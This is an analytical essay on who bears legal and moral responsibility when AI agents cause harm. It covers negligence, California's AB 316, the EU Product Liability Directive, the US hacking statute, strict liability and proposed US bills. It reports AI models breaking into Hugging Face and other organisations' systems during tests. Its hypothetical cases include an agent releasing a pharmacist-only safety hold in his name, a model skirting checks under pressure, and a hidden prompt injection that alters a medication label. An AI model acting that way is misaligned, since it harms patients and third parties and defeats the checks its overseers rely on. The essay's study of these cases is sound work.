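The Air Canada case is a less useful guide to agents that use machine learning than its fame suggests. Sookman, a Canadian technology lawyer, points out that the tribunal hardly explained why the airline had been negligent. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about the chatbot, and might have defended itself by showing how carefully it had tested the system. A company that can show such care may win the next case, because a chatbot can give a wrong answer without anyone having been careless. In an update, Sookman cites a Canadian Bar Association article saying that the chatbot was not developed using AI.

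According to Schneier, a German court went further in June 2026 and held Google liable for the AI-written summaries it shows above its search results. The court called the summaries "above all an expression of Google's business activities". Google could not avoid liability by arguing that users can check the answers themselves or know not to trust AI blindly.

Schneier explains the ruling by contrasting a phone company, which isn't liable for what callers say, with a newspaper, which is liable for what it prints. Ordinary search results mostly point to other people's words, while the AI rewrites those words into a new text. If Google is the publisher of that text, it doesn't matter that no employee wrote or read it. A claimant still has to show that the summary was false or otherwise unlawful, but not that anyone at Google intended it to be.

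That approach would make it easier to deal with MyCity, a chatbot that New York City launched to advise businesses. It told them that they could take a cut of their workers' tips and serve cheese that a rat had nibbled. Farrar (2026), in *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?*, notes that nobody at City Hall had programmed it to give these answers. But the city had chosen to give advice through a chatbot, and business owners had reason to treat its answers as the city's.

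Farrar also describes a proposal by Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain of Harvard, who borrow from medieval English animal law. They compare MyCity to a Pomeranian, a fairly harmless dog whose owner pays for what it does, and a system that controls a car to a pit bull, which needs stricter rules but still has an owner. Dangerous systems that nobody controls are wolves. Farrar likens the agents that broke into Hugging Face to wolves, but that comparison is doubtful, because OpenAI had lost control of them for a few days, as a dog's owner might, and everyone soon knew whose they were.

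These rulings support the schools' complaint about the false declaration much better than the rival's complaint about the break-in. A statement is fairly easy to attribute to a company that published it under its own name, but the catering company never presented the break-in as its own act.

### What two new statutes change

California has barred the defense that Air Canada tried. Under Assembly Bill 316, in force since January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly harmed the claimant may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

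The statute removes a defence but doesn't create a new kind of liability. If the rival caterer sued for negligence in California, it would still have to prove that the defendant owed it a duty of care, breached that duty, and thereby caused a loss the law compensates. Defendants can still present evidence about causation, whether the harm was foreseeable, and other people's share of the fault.

Courts may find it hard to separate the defences the statute forbids from those it allows. A company can no longer defend itself by saying that the agent acted by itself, but it may still be able to argue that it had no way to foresee what the agent would do, and its lawyers can describe the same facts either way. The better reading is that the agent's independence doesn't automatically excuse anyone but can still be relevant to what a careful company would have foreseen. On that reading, the statute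 doesn't adopt premise 4, because a case can still end with nobody liable.

Assembly Bill 316 does not determine whether the developer or the operator should pay. Rutherford (2026), in *OpenAI Breach Puts Every AI Agent Deployer on Notice*, reports an analysis that draws on the cybersecurity lawyer Ilia Kolochenko and concludes that existing law already makes whoever deployed the agent liable. But according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, it is still uncertain whether the company that built a model or the business that used it is to blame. OpenAI was both developer and operator when it tested its own models, so that incident wouldn't settle the matter.

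The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive covers products marketed from 9 December 2026 and explicitly counts software as a product, including AI systems and cloud software. It excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. Manufacturers are liable for defective products even if they were careful, and so is anyone who later modifies a product substantially outside the manufacturer's control.

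Suppose an agent that runs a care home's heating turns it off on a freezing night, and a resident ends up in hospital. She would have to prove that the agent was defective, that she suffered harm of a kind the directive covers, and that the defect caused it. A product is defective if it isn't as safe as people are entitled to expect or as the law requires. In deciding this, a court must consider any ability the product has to keep learning after its release. The directive's preamble adds that a manufacturer who designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm it causes. Matthias reached roughly the opposite conclusion about learning elevators.

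The resident can't be expected to explain what went wrong among billions of weights, and the directive makes her case easier to prove. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, and will presume that the product was defective if the manufacturer doesn't comply. If the technology is so complex that proof would be excessively difficult, she may only need to show that a defect, or its link to her injury, is likely.

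The manufacturer can still escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, unless the country has excluded this defence. Developers of learned agents will surely try to use it. The defence should be hard to use for well-known problems such as cheating on tests, because the standard is what anyone could have discovered, not what the manufacturer knew.

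The directive would not help the rival caterer. Only people, not companies, can claim under it, and a stolen bid is not a type of harm it covers. It covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property or data that isn't purely for professional use.

### An intrusion that nobody intended

A person who knowingly exploits a previously unknown security flaw to get into another organisation's systems commits a crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US hacking statute, as the law firm Alston & Bird (2026) notes. There may be no crime if an AI agent does this without being asked.

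Congress passed the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in 1986 with human hackers in mind. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) lists the act's main offences, which include intentionally accessing a protected computer without authorisation and obtaining information, gaining access with intent to defraud, and knowingly transmitting code to cause damage intentionally. As of August 2026, no court had decided how these requirements apply when the intruder is an AI system.

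Kiran Raj, a former senior Justice Department official, told Tucker that there was no sign that the companies had directed their agents to enter anyone else's network. Even if an agent acted intentionally, Raj thinks its intention would be "pretty hard to attribute to the companies". The agent can't be a defendant, so its intention, if it has one, doesn't count, and the people who could be defendants had no such intention.

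Cohen and colleagues think prosecutors might get round this by relying on recklessness, which means knowingly taking an unjustified risk. One clause of the act covers a person who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation and "recklessly causes damage". They argue that this clause could cover a company that tells a capable model to exploit security flaws, switches off its safeguards and leaves it some connection to the internet. OpenAI had done all of this before its models broke into Hugging Face.

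However, recklessness in this clause applies only to the damage, and the access still has to be intentional. OpenAI's staff may have recklessly risked letting the models get out, but that isn't the same as intending them to enter Hugging Face's systems.

The two precedents that Cohen and colleagues cite don't remove this difficulty. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), an appeals court upheld the conviction of Morris, a programmer whose worm had spread through university, government and military computers and caused damage without further direction from him. In *Bowen v. Porsche* (2021), a court allowed a claim that Porsche had broken the act by sending cars a software update that caused unintended damage. But Morris wrote his worm to get into other people's computers, and Porsche meant its update to enter the cars, so both intended the access even though they didn't intend the damage. The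 catering company and OpenAI intended neither the access nor the damage.

Prosecutors would have a better case against a company that kept running an agent after learning that it broke into other systems nearly every time it ran. Courts sometimes treat people as intending what they know is practically certain to happen. But a company that knows only that its agent might break in once in ten thousand tasks doesn't intend a break-in, even if taking that chance is reckless.

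Sometimes even the agent may not have had the state of mind that would make a human intruder guilty. Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that its models had entered the systems of three organisations during security tests. Cohen and colleagues explain that Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left some test environments connected. A person in that position might honestly have believed she was attacking a practice target, and that belief would have been a good defence.

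The intent requirement also affects civil cases. Victims can sue under the act only for losses that result from a violation, so a rival that can't show intentional access can't use it to claim compensation. The rival would have to sue for negligence instead, with the difficulties that involves. Hugging Face might have tested these questions in court, but Asharq Al-Awsat's *When Rogue AI Launches a Cyberattack, Who Is Legally Responsible?* (2026) reports that the company's chief executive said it was not taking legal action at the time.

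Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate subcommittee in September 2026 that the Hugging Face attack was a concrete example of AI agents exposing gaps in the law on cyberattacks. LaCasse's *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* reports that Ohm suggested amending the hacking statute so that victims could sue developers and deployers when an agent commits an attack. Stanciuc reports that Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, gave Bloomberg a broader warning that an agent might do something that would be criminal if a person did it, "and yet no one could be liable under current law".

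Weil's warning is right about some cases, but not about every break-in that nobody asked for. A company that ignored clear signs of danger may be liable in negligence even if it committed no crime. The gap in liability is worst where everyone took reasonable care, or where the only loss is a kind that negligence law doesn't cover.

Government policy hasn't closed the gap. In June 2026 President Trump ordered prosecutors to prioritize cases against people who use AI to break into computers illegally, but an executive order can't change what the statute requires them to prove. FBI Director Kash Patel told Congress that the bureau should go after people who create such models "with the intention to commit a criminal act". That would exclude a company whose agent broke into a computer without being asked to. Several bills before Congress would change the rules for developers.

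Cohen and colleagues advise companies to document each decision to reduce an agent's safeguards, including the risks they considered and who approved it. They say such a record can be an effective defence against a charge of recklessness. It could also help the other side, because recklessness requires awareness of the risk, and a memo describing the risk proves that someone was aware of it.

### Agents that recruit people

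In the break-in, the agent carries out the harmful act and no person knows about it. An agent could also plan a crime and have people carry it out without knowing what they are doing. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, considers agents that hire people through sites such as Fiverr and Upwork. The site RentAHuman already lets agents hire people for physical tasks. One agent advertised for someone to meet its user outside a club in Barcelona at exactly 19:30 with a cold Pepsi.

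Suppose the caterer's agent can't get into the rival's server, so it hires a courier to collect a box of papers from the rival's reception desk. It tells her the papers belong to her client, and she delivers them to an office where someone scans them for the agent. The courier has taken another company's property, but she isn't a thief, because she honestly believes she is collecting it for its owner.

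If a manager had planned this, he would be guilty under the principle of innocent agency, which treats someone who gets an unwitting person to carry out a crime as if he had done it himself. For example, a man who asks a nurse to give a patient an injection without telling her that it contains poison is guilty of murder if the patient dies. But the principle applies only if there is a guilty person behind the innocent one. The caterer's managers asked only for a contract, and Krook argues that an AI agent can't have criminal intent under current law. So it is possible that nobody is guilty of stealing the papers, even though two people moved them as planned.

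The courier's excuse depends on what she knows. If the agent tells her to wear a borrowed uniform and give a false name, she should begin to suspect something. Courts can treat people who deliberately ignore the obvious as if they knew, which the Singapore judges in *Quoine* called "Nelsonian knowledge". An agent could divide the job so that one person borrows the uniform, another collects the box and a third scans the papers, and none of them sees enough to become suspicious.

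An agent might also encourage someone who already means to commit a crime. In 2021, Jaswant Singh Chail told a chatbot companion on the app Replika that he was an assassin, and it replied "I'm impressed". When he said he intended to kill the Queen, it called this "very wise". Police arrested him carrying a crossbow in the grounds of Windsor Castle. Krook reports that the judge considered the chatbot's encouragement part of the reason for Chail's actions, and argues that a person who had said the same things would probably have been guilty as an accessory. Very little encouragement is needed to make someone an accessory in English law. In one case, the Court of Appeal thought it would be enough to answer "oh goody" to a man who says he is going to kill his wife.

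A court convicted Chail, who knew what he was doing, but the law had no way to convict his accomplice. The courier's case is worse because the agent supplies the whole plan and every human involved may be innocent. Krook proposes holding both users and hired workers strictly liable for risks that are common knowledge. This is easier to defend for users, who choose to give an agent a credit card and a goal, than for a courier who has seen only one part of the plan.

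## Dividing responsibility by control and knowledge

The courier who collects the rival caterer's papers is innocent because she can't tell whose they are. One replacement for premise 4 applies the same standard to developers, operators and users, holding each responsible for what they could control and should have known. We can apply this rule without settling what the machine understands. But unlike premise 4, it doesn't guarantee that anyone is to blame for a given harm, and it doesn't specify how much control and knowledge is enough.

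### Meaningful human control

Campaigners against autonomous weapons want people to keep "meaningful human control" over the use of force. Many governments agree, but the phrase caught on before anyone had defined it in detail. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) propose two conditions for such control, tracking and tracing. They adapt Fischer and Ravizza's account of reasons-responsiveness by counting the machine a person acts through as part of the process behind the act.

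A system meets the tracking condition if its behaviour responds to the relevant human reasons and to the facts that bear on them. Suppose a commander would call off an attack if there were children near the target. Her weapon has to detect children when they are there, not report them when they aren't, and hold its fire if it finds any.

A system can give good results without tracking the right thing, as the X-ray system that learned to recognise hospitals did. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of a classifier that told wolves from huskies by detecting snow in the background.

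A machine can track reasons without understanding them, as a thermometer tracks the temperature. People can make tracking easier by simplifying the machine's surroundings. A self-driving car that can't cope with cyclists might still be under meaningful human control if it had its own lane. Likewise, a travel company could let its booking agent buy only refundable tickets, so that most of its mistakes would be easy to undo.

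Tracking is hard to verify in a learned agent. Even if the agent passes tests like the one with the care home's heating, it will meet combinations of facts that nobody tested, and it may have learned the equivalent of looking for snow. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven ask only for reasonable reliability, and how much is reasonable depends on what the agent is for.

People's reasons also conflict. The travel company may want to fill its partners' hotels while the customer wants the cheapest room. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that deciding whose reasons are relevant is a moral question, which their definition doesn't answer. They also accept that people can have meaningful control over a system and use the system for evil. If a commander knows that her weapon can't comply with the laws of war and uses it for an unlawful attack, the weapon is doing what she wants, which is why she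 is clearly guilty.

The tracing condition requires at least one person who designs, runs or uses the system to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. She must also understand that others may legitimately hold her responsible for those effects. Suppose a weapon's programmers know its limits but assume that commanders will answer for its use. The commanders accept that responsibility, but overestimate the weapon because they have had too little training. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think this creates a responsibility gap, because nobody has both kinds of understanding.

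With AI agents, knowledge of the risks is likely to be split between developer and customer. A developer may know how often its model cheats, but not that a customer has connected the model to medical records. The customer knows about the records but may never have read the test results. *Towards Requirements Engineering for GenAI-Enabled Software* (Mao, Keung et al., 2025) describes a similar mismatch, in which developers can't see how models reach their conclusions, users can't fully control the models, and organisations often struggle to trace decisions afterwards. The paper proposes that engineers specify human oversight in advance, as they do safety and security, including who can review or overrule the system.

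But someone can still be to blame when understanding is split. If the customer could easily have read the test results, its ignorance is no excuse. The commanders' overconfidence excuses them only if nobody could have expected them to know better, and even then someone may be to blame for not training them.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's discussion of pilots suggests a better way to divide responsibility. A pilot can't inspect every part of her aircraft, but before take-off she has to check, or have others check, that its systems will let her do what she ought to do. If she neglects this and later can't override a system to avoid a collision, she is responsible because she neglected the check. Designers also have a duty not to make such checks too difficult.

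Operators of AI agents could likewise have a duty to find out how an agent behaves before they give it access to anything important, and developers could have a duty to tell operators what they need to know. This also makes the tracing condition easier to meet than it sounds, because no one has to explain a model's billions of weights. An operator can know that a model makes up missing data in 2% of cases without knowing why.

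Santoni de Sio and Mecacci recommend designing for meaningful human control to address all four responsibility gaps they identify. This approach should help most with active responsibility, because tracing requires someone who can prevent harm and knows that doing so is her job. It can't ensure that someone is culpable when everyone has done their job well.

### Answering for harm without being at fault

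Some philosophers think people can owe an answer for harm that wasn't their fault. In *Find the Gap*, Vallor and Vierkant (2024) describe someone who borrows a friend's car and parks it safely before a passing car sideswipes it. The borrower isn't to blame, but she owes her friend an account of what happened, and probably help with the police report.

Vallor and Vierkant call knowledge and control a "red herring" in this debate, because people often lack both. A clinician may miss a diagnosis and have no idea why, even in hindsight. She must still answer to her patient, and his distress may make her more careful next time. Vallor and Vierkant think much of the point of holding people responsible is to train them to be more responsible in future.

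Now suppose the patient uploads his test results to an AI system, which gives him the wrong diagnosis. The only medical professional involved checks samples of the system's results, as part of a team of engineers and data scientists. Nobody on the team has met the patient. He doesn't know whom to ask for an explanation, and perhaps nobody on the team thinks it is their job to give one. If a single doctor had invented, built and deployed the system, he would know whom to ask, even if she understood its mistake no better than the team did.

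Vallor and Vierkant conclude that no one whom the patient trusted is exposed to his reaction, which they call a "vulnerability gap". Their examples are convincing about who should answer, but don't show that knowledge and control are irrelevant to blame. The clinician who can't explain her mistake deserves blame only if she was careless.

One way to make sure that someone answers for what an AI agent does is to have a person volunteer. Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens have proposed that military commanders should accept blame in advance for whatever their autonomous weapons do, as a condition of holding the post. Kiener (2022), in *Can we Bridge AI's responsibility gap at Will?*, objects that nobody can become blameworthy by agreeing to be. A commander who was at fault deserves blame whether or not she accepted it, and accepting blame doesn't make her deserve it if she wasn't at fault, just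 as declaring himself worthy of hate doesn't make it fitting to hate someone.

Kiener replies that people can take on a different kind of responsibility at will. When you promise to help a friend move house, you create a duty to help. Similarly, someone involved in building or using an AI system can make herself answerable for harm it has already caused. She then owes the victims an explanation, and perhaps an apology and steps to prevent a repeat. Someone with no connection to the system can't do this, and victims might find the attempt insulting.

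This seems right, but it means that answers come only when someone volunteers them, and a company's lawyers will often advise it to say nothing. Kiener suggests that some roles could require people to accept answerability in advance. This is fairer than requiring them to accept blame, because giving an explanation is less of a burden than being punished.

In *Mind the Gap*, Goetze (2022) uses "moral entanglement" to explain why the people who build autonomous systems ought to take responsibility for them. We can be so closely bound up with what someone or something else does that it would be wrong to treat it as none of our business. For example, a mother whose small son breaks a neighbour's window should apologise and offer to pay, even if she was watching him properly. On this view, a developer should likewise come forward because of its connection with its model, and doing so is more than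 generosity. People can be entangled to different degrees, and an engineer who wrote a minor component is presumably less entangled than the executive who decided to release the model.

In a later paper, *AI and Responsibility*, Kiener argues that people may be answerable without volunteering. Someone who causes a kind of harm she had a duty to guard against must answer for it, even if she took every precaution. In the model case, from the philosopher Bernard Williams, a lorry driver runs over a child through no fault of his own. He would insult the child's parents if he shrugged it off as bad luck that had nothing to do with him. He owes them an account of what happened and of the care he took.

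Kiener applies this to a self-driving car that speeds up whenever its sensors detect a clear road. Carol designed the software, which sometimes mistakes a brief break in the fog for safe conditions. Dan, the owner, has fitted tyres that save fuel but grip less well in the wet. The car speeds up during such a break, skids and crashes. Neither the software nor the tyres alone would have caused the crash, but Carol and Dan must both answer for it, as must others who contributed, such as testers and regulators. Kiener therefore thinks AI creates an abundance of responsibility instead of a gap.

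Having so many responsible people may not help a victim. If thirty people owe her an answer, each can wait for someone else to give it, and she is no better off than the patient with the wrong diagnosis. Kiener agrees that the practical difficulty is dealing with so many responsible people. The obvious remedy is for operators to name someone in advance who will answer to victims and has the power to get information from everyone else.

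### Blaming the nearest person

Naming one person as responsible for an automated system's failure risks blaming someone who had little control over it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for such a person. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, but a moral crumple zone protects the technology and its makers at the expense of the nearest human, often an employee such as a pilot.

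The Therac-25 accidents show how this could happen. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one of the radiation machine's operators testified that she had got used to its many cryptic error messages, most of which had nothing to do with patients' safety. She tended to ignore them, and so failed to notice when the machine was set to give an overdose. The machine's designers had, in effect, taught her that its warnings didn't matter, so it is too simple to say that she should have read the message.

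Other workers can't influence the outcome at all. Vallor and Vierkant describe an airline desk agent facing passengers whom an automated system has stranded. Ten years ago she could have phoned the operations team and argued for them, but now she can do little more than point them to an app. The passengers can get angry with her, but they can't fairly blame her, and she can't answer for what happened. She also loses the chance to do her job well.

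This is a serious objection to premise 4 and any other rule that automatically makes operators or their staff responsible, but not to dividing responsibility by control and knowledge, which would excuse the desk agent. But companies can easily abuse the tracing condition by giving someone a checklist and a signature box. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, who lists what a general would have to consider before using an autonomous weapon. The list includes the weapon's accuracy, whether the enemy could take it over, and whether her staff could switch it off in time. They doubt that commanders will manage all this just because official procedures require it.

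Before blaming the person who approved an agent's action, we should ask whether she had the time and information to spot the problem and the authority to stop it. If she didn't, the blame should go to whoever designed her job, unless they have an excuse too. The same applies to a small business that deploys an agent, since its only influence over the model may be a page of instructions.

### The developers' own division of duties

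AI developers have begun to divide these duties in the rules they publish for their models. Anthropic's constitution for Claude compares an operator to an employer whom Claude should trust within limits. Operators can restrict what Claude does for users, but can't turn it against users' basic interests. By accepting Anthropic's usage policies, they also take responsibility for the appropriate use of Claude on their platforms. Claude should trust users somewhat less by default, roughly as it would trust an adult member of the public.

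OpenAI's *Model Spec*, its published guide to how its models should behave, ranks instructions by who gives them. OpenAI's own rules come first, then those of the operator, whom OpenAI confusingly calls the "developer", and then the user's. Both companies tell their models that instructions in a web page, an email or a tool's output have no authority of their own. The models should treat them as information about what the source contains.

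These documents are good evidence of what each party could expect, although they aren't contracts with the people agents harm, and the companies that wrote them have a stake in how the duties are divided. An operator that has accepted the usage policies can hardly say it thought supervision was someone else's job, and a developer that publishes a rule against obeying instructions in emails can't say it never thought of the danger.

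The rules also assume that the model can interpret instructions and refuse some of them. To follow the rule about users' basic interests, a model has to recognise when an operator's instruction would harm those interests. Anthropic also asks Claude to hold its unprompted actions to a higher standard than its instructed ones. The constitution compares this with a financial adviser, who is more to blame for bad investments he makes on his own initiative than for those his client insisted on. Here, as in the law on superior orders, an instruction can lessen blame but does not excuse everything.

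A developer that relies on rules telling its model to refuse harmful instructions can't consistently argue that the model only follows instructions and understands none of them, because telling such a model to refuse would be no safeguard. A developer that counts refusal as a safeguard is responsible for testing how well it works, but this doesn't make the model responsible for a failure to refuse.

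### One overdose, five causes

Suppose a pharmacy chain, the operator, runs an agent built on another company's model. The agent reads prescriptions, writes the labels and orders the medicine from a warehouse, which prints each label and posts the pack to the patient. Owen, a pharmacist, is the user. One patient, Teresa, takes 10 mg of methotrexate once a week for arthritis. Taking it daily would give her seven times the right dose, which can be fatal, so the chain's software holds any methotrexate order that isn't marked "weekly" until a pharmacist confirms it.

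In each version of the case, Teresa receives a pack labelled with instructions to take the drug every day, and she ends up in hospital.

**The user asked for the harm.** Owen has a grudge against Teresa, so he tells the agent to order a daily dose and confirms the order when the software holds it. He is fully to blame, and premise 1 is true of what the agent did. The chain and the developer probably aren't to blame, because a pharmacist who wants to poison a patient could do it by hand. But a human assistant might have refused, as many of the people in Köbis and colleagues' experiments did. If the chain replaced such an assistant with an agent that never questions a pharmacist, it removed a safeguard and should have considered adding another.

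**The user set a careless goal.** The doctor has forgotten to write how often Teresa should take the drug. It is late, and Owen tells the agent, "Empty the queue by five, and stop asking me questions." The agent guesses "daily", the most common instruction for tablets. When the software holds the order, the agent confirms it in Owen's name.

Owen is to blame for forbidding the questions because, as a pharmacist, he should know what they are for, even though he didn't want an overdose. The chain is to blame for letting the agent release a hold that only a pharmacist should release. The developer shares the blame if it knew from its tests that the model gets around checks when someone hurries it and didn't warn the chain. The doctor's omission matters too, though doctors leave things out often enough that a pharmacy should be ready for it.

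**The operator removed a check.** Branches complain that the holds cause delays, so the chain's managers switch them off and tell pharmacists to review the agent's orders instead. The agent misreads the doctor's handwriting and orders a daily dose. Owen has 600 orders to review in an eight-hour shift, which gives him at most 48 seconds for each, and he misses the error.

The employee whose name is on the approval risks becoming a moral crumple zone, a person blamed for a failure he had little control over. Most of the blame belongs to the managers, who knew why the holds existed and gave him a task that nobody could do reliably. He may deserve a little blame if he could have objected and didn't. The developer isn't to blame if it told customers how often the model misreads handwriting.

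**Training left an unknown flaw.** Teresa reads Portuguese, so the agent writes her label in Portuguese. It correctly marks the order "weekly", and the software lets the order through, but the label says "every day". The model makes this mistake in about one Portuguese label in 50,000. Before launch, the two companies had Portuguese speakers check 10,000 labels. The chance of finding no errors in that many labels is (1 − 1/50,000)^10,000, or about 82%. The companies would have had to check about 150,000 labels to have a 95% chance of finding at least one error. Suppose also that the human translators whom the agent replaced made mistakes more often than this.

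After the accident it is easy to think of a precaution, such as using a fixed translation of "once a week" for dangerous drugs. If other companies had already seen models confuse days and weeks, the flaw wasn't really unknown, and a careful company would have taken that precaution. But if nobody had seen this error and the testing met a high standard, it is hard to find anyone who deserves blame.

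This way of dividing responsibility leaves some harms for which no one is responsible. *The risks of autonomous machines* argues that this is not a responsibility gap, because some harms are blameless. Much like Simpson and Müller, it asks whether the level of risk was acceptable, and an agent that makes fewer mistakes than people may well pass that test. If it fails, those who built, sold or regulated it are to blame.

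On Kiener's view, both companies still owe Teresa an answer, because they contributed to the harm and had a duty to guard against wrong labels. They should tell her what went wrong, show her how they tested the agent, and fix it before it labels another pack. Da Silva's *When to fill responsibility gaps* (2024) proposes calling on a particular person to address such a harm only if, among other conditions, the harm is more than trivial and nothing else would achieve the same good. Teresa's injury is serious enough, and the chain is the natural party to call on, because she trusted it with her prescription and it can get information from the developer.

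An outsider hides a line of text in an electronic prescription, telling the agent to mark methotrexate orders "weekly" but to write "every day" on the labels. The agent obeys. The outsider is to blame, even if the police never find them.

The companies may be to blame as well. Planted instructions are a well-known form of attack, and developers publish rules that forbid their models to obey them. The developer should have measured how often its model obeys them anyway and told the chain the result. The chain should have had ordinary software compare each label with the order before the pack left the warehouse. If both took such precautions and the attacker used a trick no one had seen before, they owe Teresa an explanation but not an admission of guilt.

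When the companies are blameless and the attacker can't be found, Teresa is in much the same position as in the case of the unknown flaw. She may get a full explanation and a sincere apology but no compensation for the three months she couldn't work.

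## Liability without proof of fault

If neither the pharmacy chain nor the developer was careless, Teresa has no negligence claim. She bears the loss when the agent goes wrong, even though both companies earn money from it. Strict liability is another replacement for premise 4. It makes whoever creates a risk pay for the resulting harm, even if they were careful.

### Why make a careful developer pay

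The main economic argument for strict liability is that it encourages companies to take worthwhile precautions before anyone gets hurt. Suppose a developer is about to release an agent that has a 4% chance of causing $10 million of harm to strangers. A $100,000 precaution, such as another round of testing, would cut the chance to 1%. The expected harm (the chance multiplied by the amount) would fall from $400,000 to $100,000, so the precaution is worth its price.

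Negligence law gives the developer a good reason to take the precaution. A court would probably find it careless to skip such a cheap precaution, so skipping it would cost the developer $400,000 in expected damages. Taking it costs $100,000, and the developer owes nothing more even if the harm occurs. The developer would also take the precaution under strict liability, because its total expected cost would be $200,000 with the precaution and $400,000 without.

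The two rules differ in whether the developer releases the agent at all. Suppose the release is worth $150,000 to the developer before these costs, and nobody else gains from it:

| | Negligence | Strict liability |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the release | $150,000 | $150,000 |
| Cost of the precaution | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Damages the developer expects to pay | $0 | $100,000 |
| Developer's expected result | $50,000 gain | $50,000 loss |
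| Harm that victims expect to bear | $100,000 | $0 |

Under negligence, the developer releases the agent even though the release is worth $150,000 and costs society $200,000, counting both the precaution and the remaining harm. The developer profits because strangers bear half the cost. Under strict liability, it would expect to lose money, so it would not release the agent.

Strict liability also gives developers a reason to look for precautions that no court would think of. To win a negligence case, a victim usually has to identify something the developer should have done differently. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from AI, argues in *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) that this is an impossible burden when only a few companies have access to the facts about training and safety. A developer that pays for all the harm has to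 decide for itself which precautions are worth taking, and it knows more about them than a court does.

### Developers that cannot pay

If the developer has only $2 million, instead of the $10 million assumed so far, it can't lose more than $2 million, however much harm its agent does. Skipping the precaution then has an expected cost to the developer of 4% of $2 million, or $80,000. Taking it costs $100,000 plus an expected 1% of $2 million, or $120,000 in total. So the developer skips the precaution and releases the agent, because it expects to gain $70,000, even though the expected harm is $400,000.

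Negligence would not help here either, since $80,000 is also less than the $100,000 the precaution costs. But with assets of $3 million, the developer would take the precaution under negligence and skip it under strict liability. Skipping it would cost $120,000 under either rule. Taking it would cost $100,000 under negligence, which removes all liability for a developer who takes the precaution, but $130,000 under strict liability, because the developer still has to pay if the harm occurs. For a small company whose agent could do great damage, strict liability on its own can therefore lead to less care than negligence would.

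The usual remedy is mandatory insurance. If the law required the developer to insure against the full $10 million, an insurer that inspected its work would charge about $400,000 without the precaution and $100,000 with it, plus a margin. The developer would again take the precaution and decide that a release worth $150,000 isn't worth making. But if the insurer can't tell careful developers from careless ones, it has to charge them all the same premium, and nobody saves money by being careful. To tell them apart, insurers would need test results and incident records, probably checked by outsiders. Some of that checking may begin soon. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House's Super Intelligence Force has given frontier developers, the companies that build the most advanced models, until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

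Insurers may not want to cover AI developers, though. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) proposes four government measures to help create a proper market for AI insurance. Without such a market, a law requiring developers to insure would amount to a ban.

The law professor Gabriel Weil has a different remedy for harms that developers couldn't pay for. Weil (2024) argued in *The Pros and Cons of California's Proposed SB-1047 AI Safety Law* that the creators of frontier models should be strictly liable for the harm those models cause. In other work he has proposed punitive damages, which go beyond the victim's loss, for near misses, where an AI system does a small amount of harm but could easily have caused a disaster.

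Suppose there are five near misses for every disaster, so the developer with $2 million has a 20% chance of a near miss without the precaution and a 5% chance with it. A disaster would leave $8 million in damages unpaid. A court could spread that sum over the five near misses by adding $1.6 million to the damages for each. Skipping the precaution would then cost the developer, on average, $80,000 for disasters and $320,000 for near misses, or $400,000 in total. Taking it would cost $100,000 for the precaution and, on average, $20,000 for disasters and $80,000 for near misses, or $200,000 in total. A developer with $10 million would face the same totals.

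Courts would have to estimate the probability and cost of a disaster that never happened. American courts also generally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, and the US Supreme Court has said that awards of ten or more times the actual loss will seldom be constitutional. An extra $1.6 million for $20,000 of damage would be eighty times the loss.

### The White House and the Senate hearing

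The Trump administration says it wants to rely on existing liability law. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that safety is best guaranteed if "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". Stanciuc reports that Bessent and David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, think existing liability law works better than new rules. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, expects conflicts over who will have to pay.

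Read literally, Bessent's sentence describes strict liability, which existing law mostly does not impose. Congress or the states would have to change the law to make the creators of AI liable for whatever they build.

On 30 September 2026, a Senate subcommittee held a hearing on attacks by "rogue" AI agents. The day before, AI executives had met President Trump and signed safety commitments that he called "morally binding". The subcommittee's Republican chairman, Josh Hawley, wanted something enforceable. According to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026), he said that agents are a product, and that if a company recklessly makes one that shuts down a bank or crashes a hospital's emergency room, the people who made it should be responsible.

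Hawley had little support from his own party. Rick Scott and Joni Ernst stressed the need to keep up with China. Democrats focused on mandatory safety standards, and Andy Kim doubted that voluntary commitments from companies would be enough.

The law professor Paul Ohm gave the administration's position some support. He told the senators that state tort law and the federal ban on unfair and deceptive trade practices could already be used against AI companies, and he praised the common law for adapting old principles to new situations. But he also urged Congress to adopt strict liability. LaCasse reports that Ohm proposed it for developers and deployers when an AI-related cyber incident leads to serious physical injury or death. That would cover a patient who dies because an agent shuts down a hospital's computers, but not Hugging Face or the caterer that lost its contract, since nobody was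 physically hurt in either case.

### Five proposals

Four federal proposals and one model bill for the states would make it easier to recover damages from AI companies. None of them is law, and they differ a great deal in what a victim would have to prove:

| Proposal | Who could have to pay | What the other side must prove | Stage reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | Developers, and deployers in some cases | A defective design, inadequate warning, broken warranty or unreasonably dangerous product | Introduced in the Senate, September 2025 |
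| AI Agent Accountability Act | Operators and developers | Recklessness by the operator, or a lack of reasonable safeguards by the developer | Announced September 2026 |
| CLAIM Act | Developers | Harm, but not carelessness | Draft, October 2026 |
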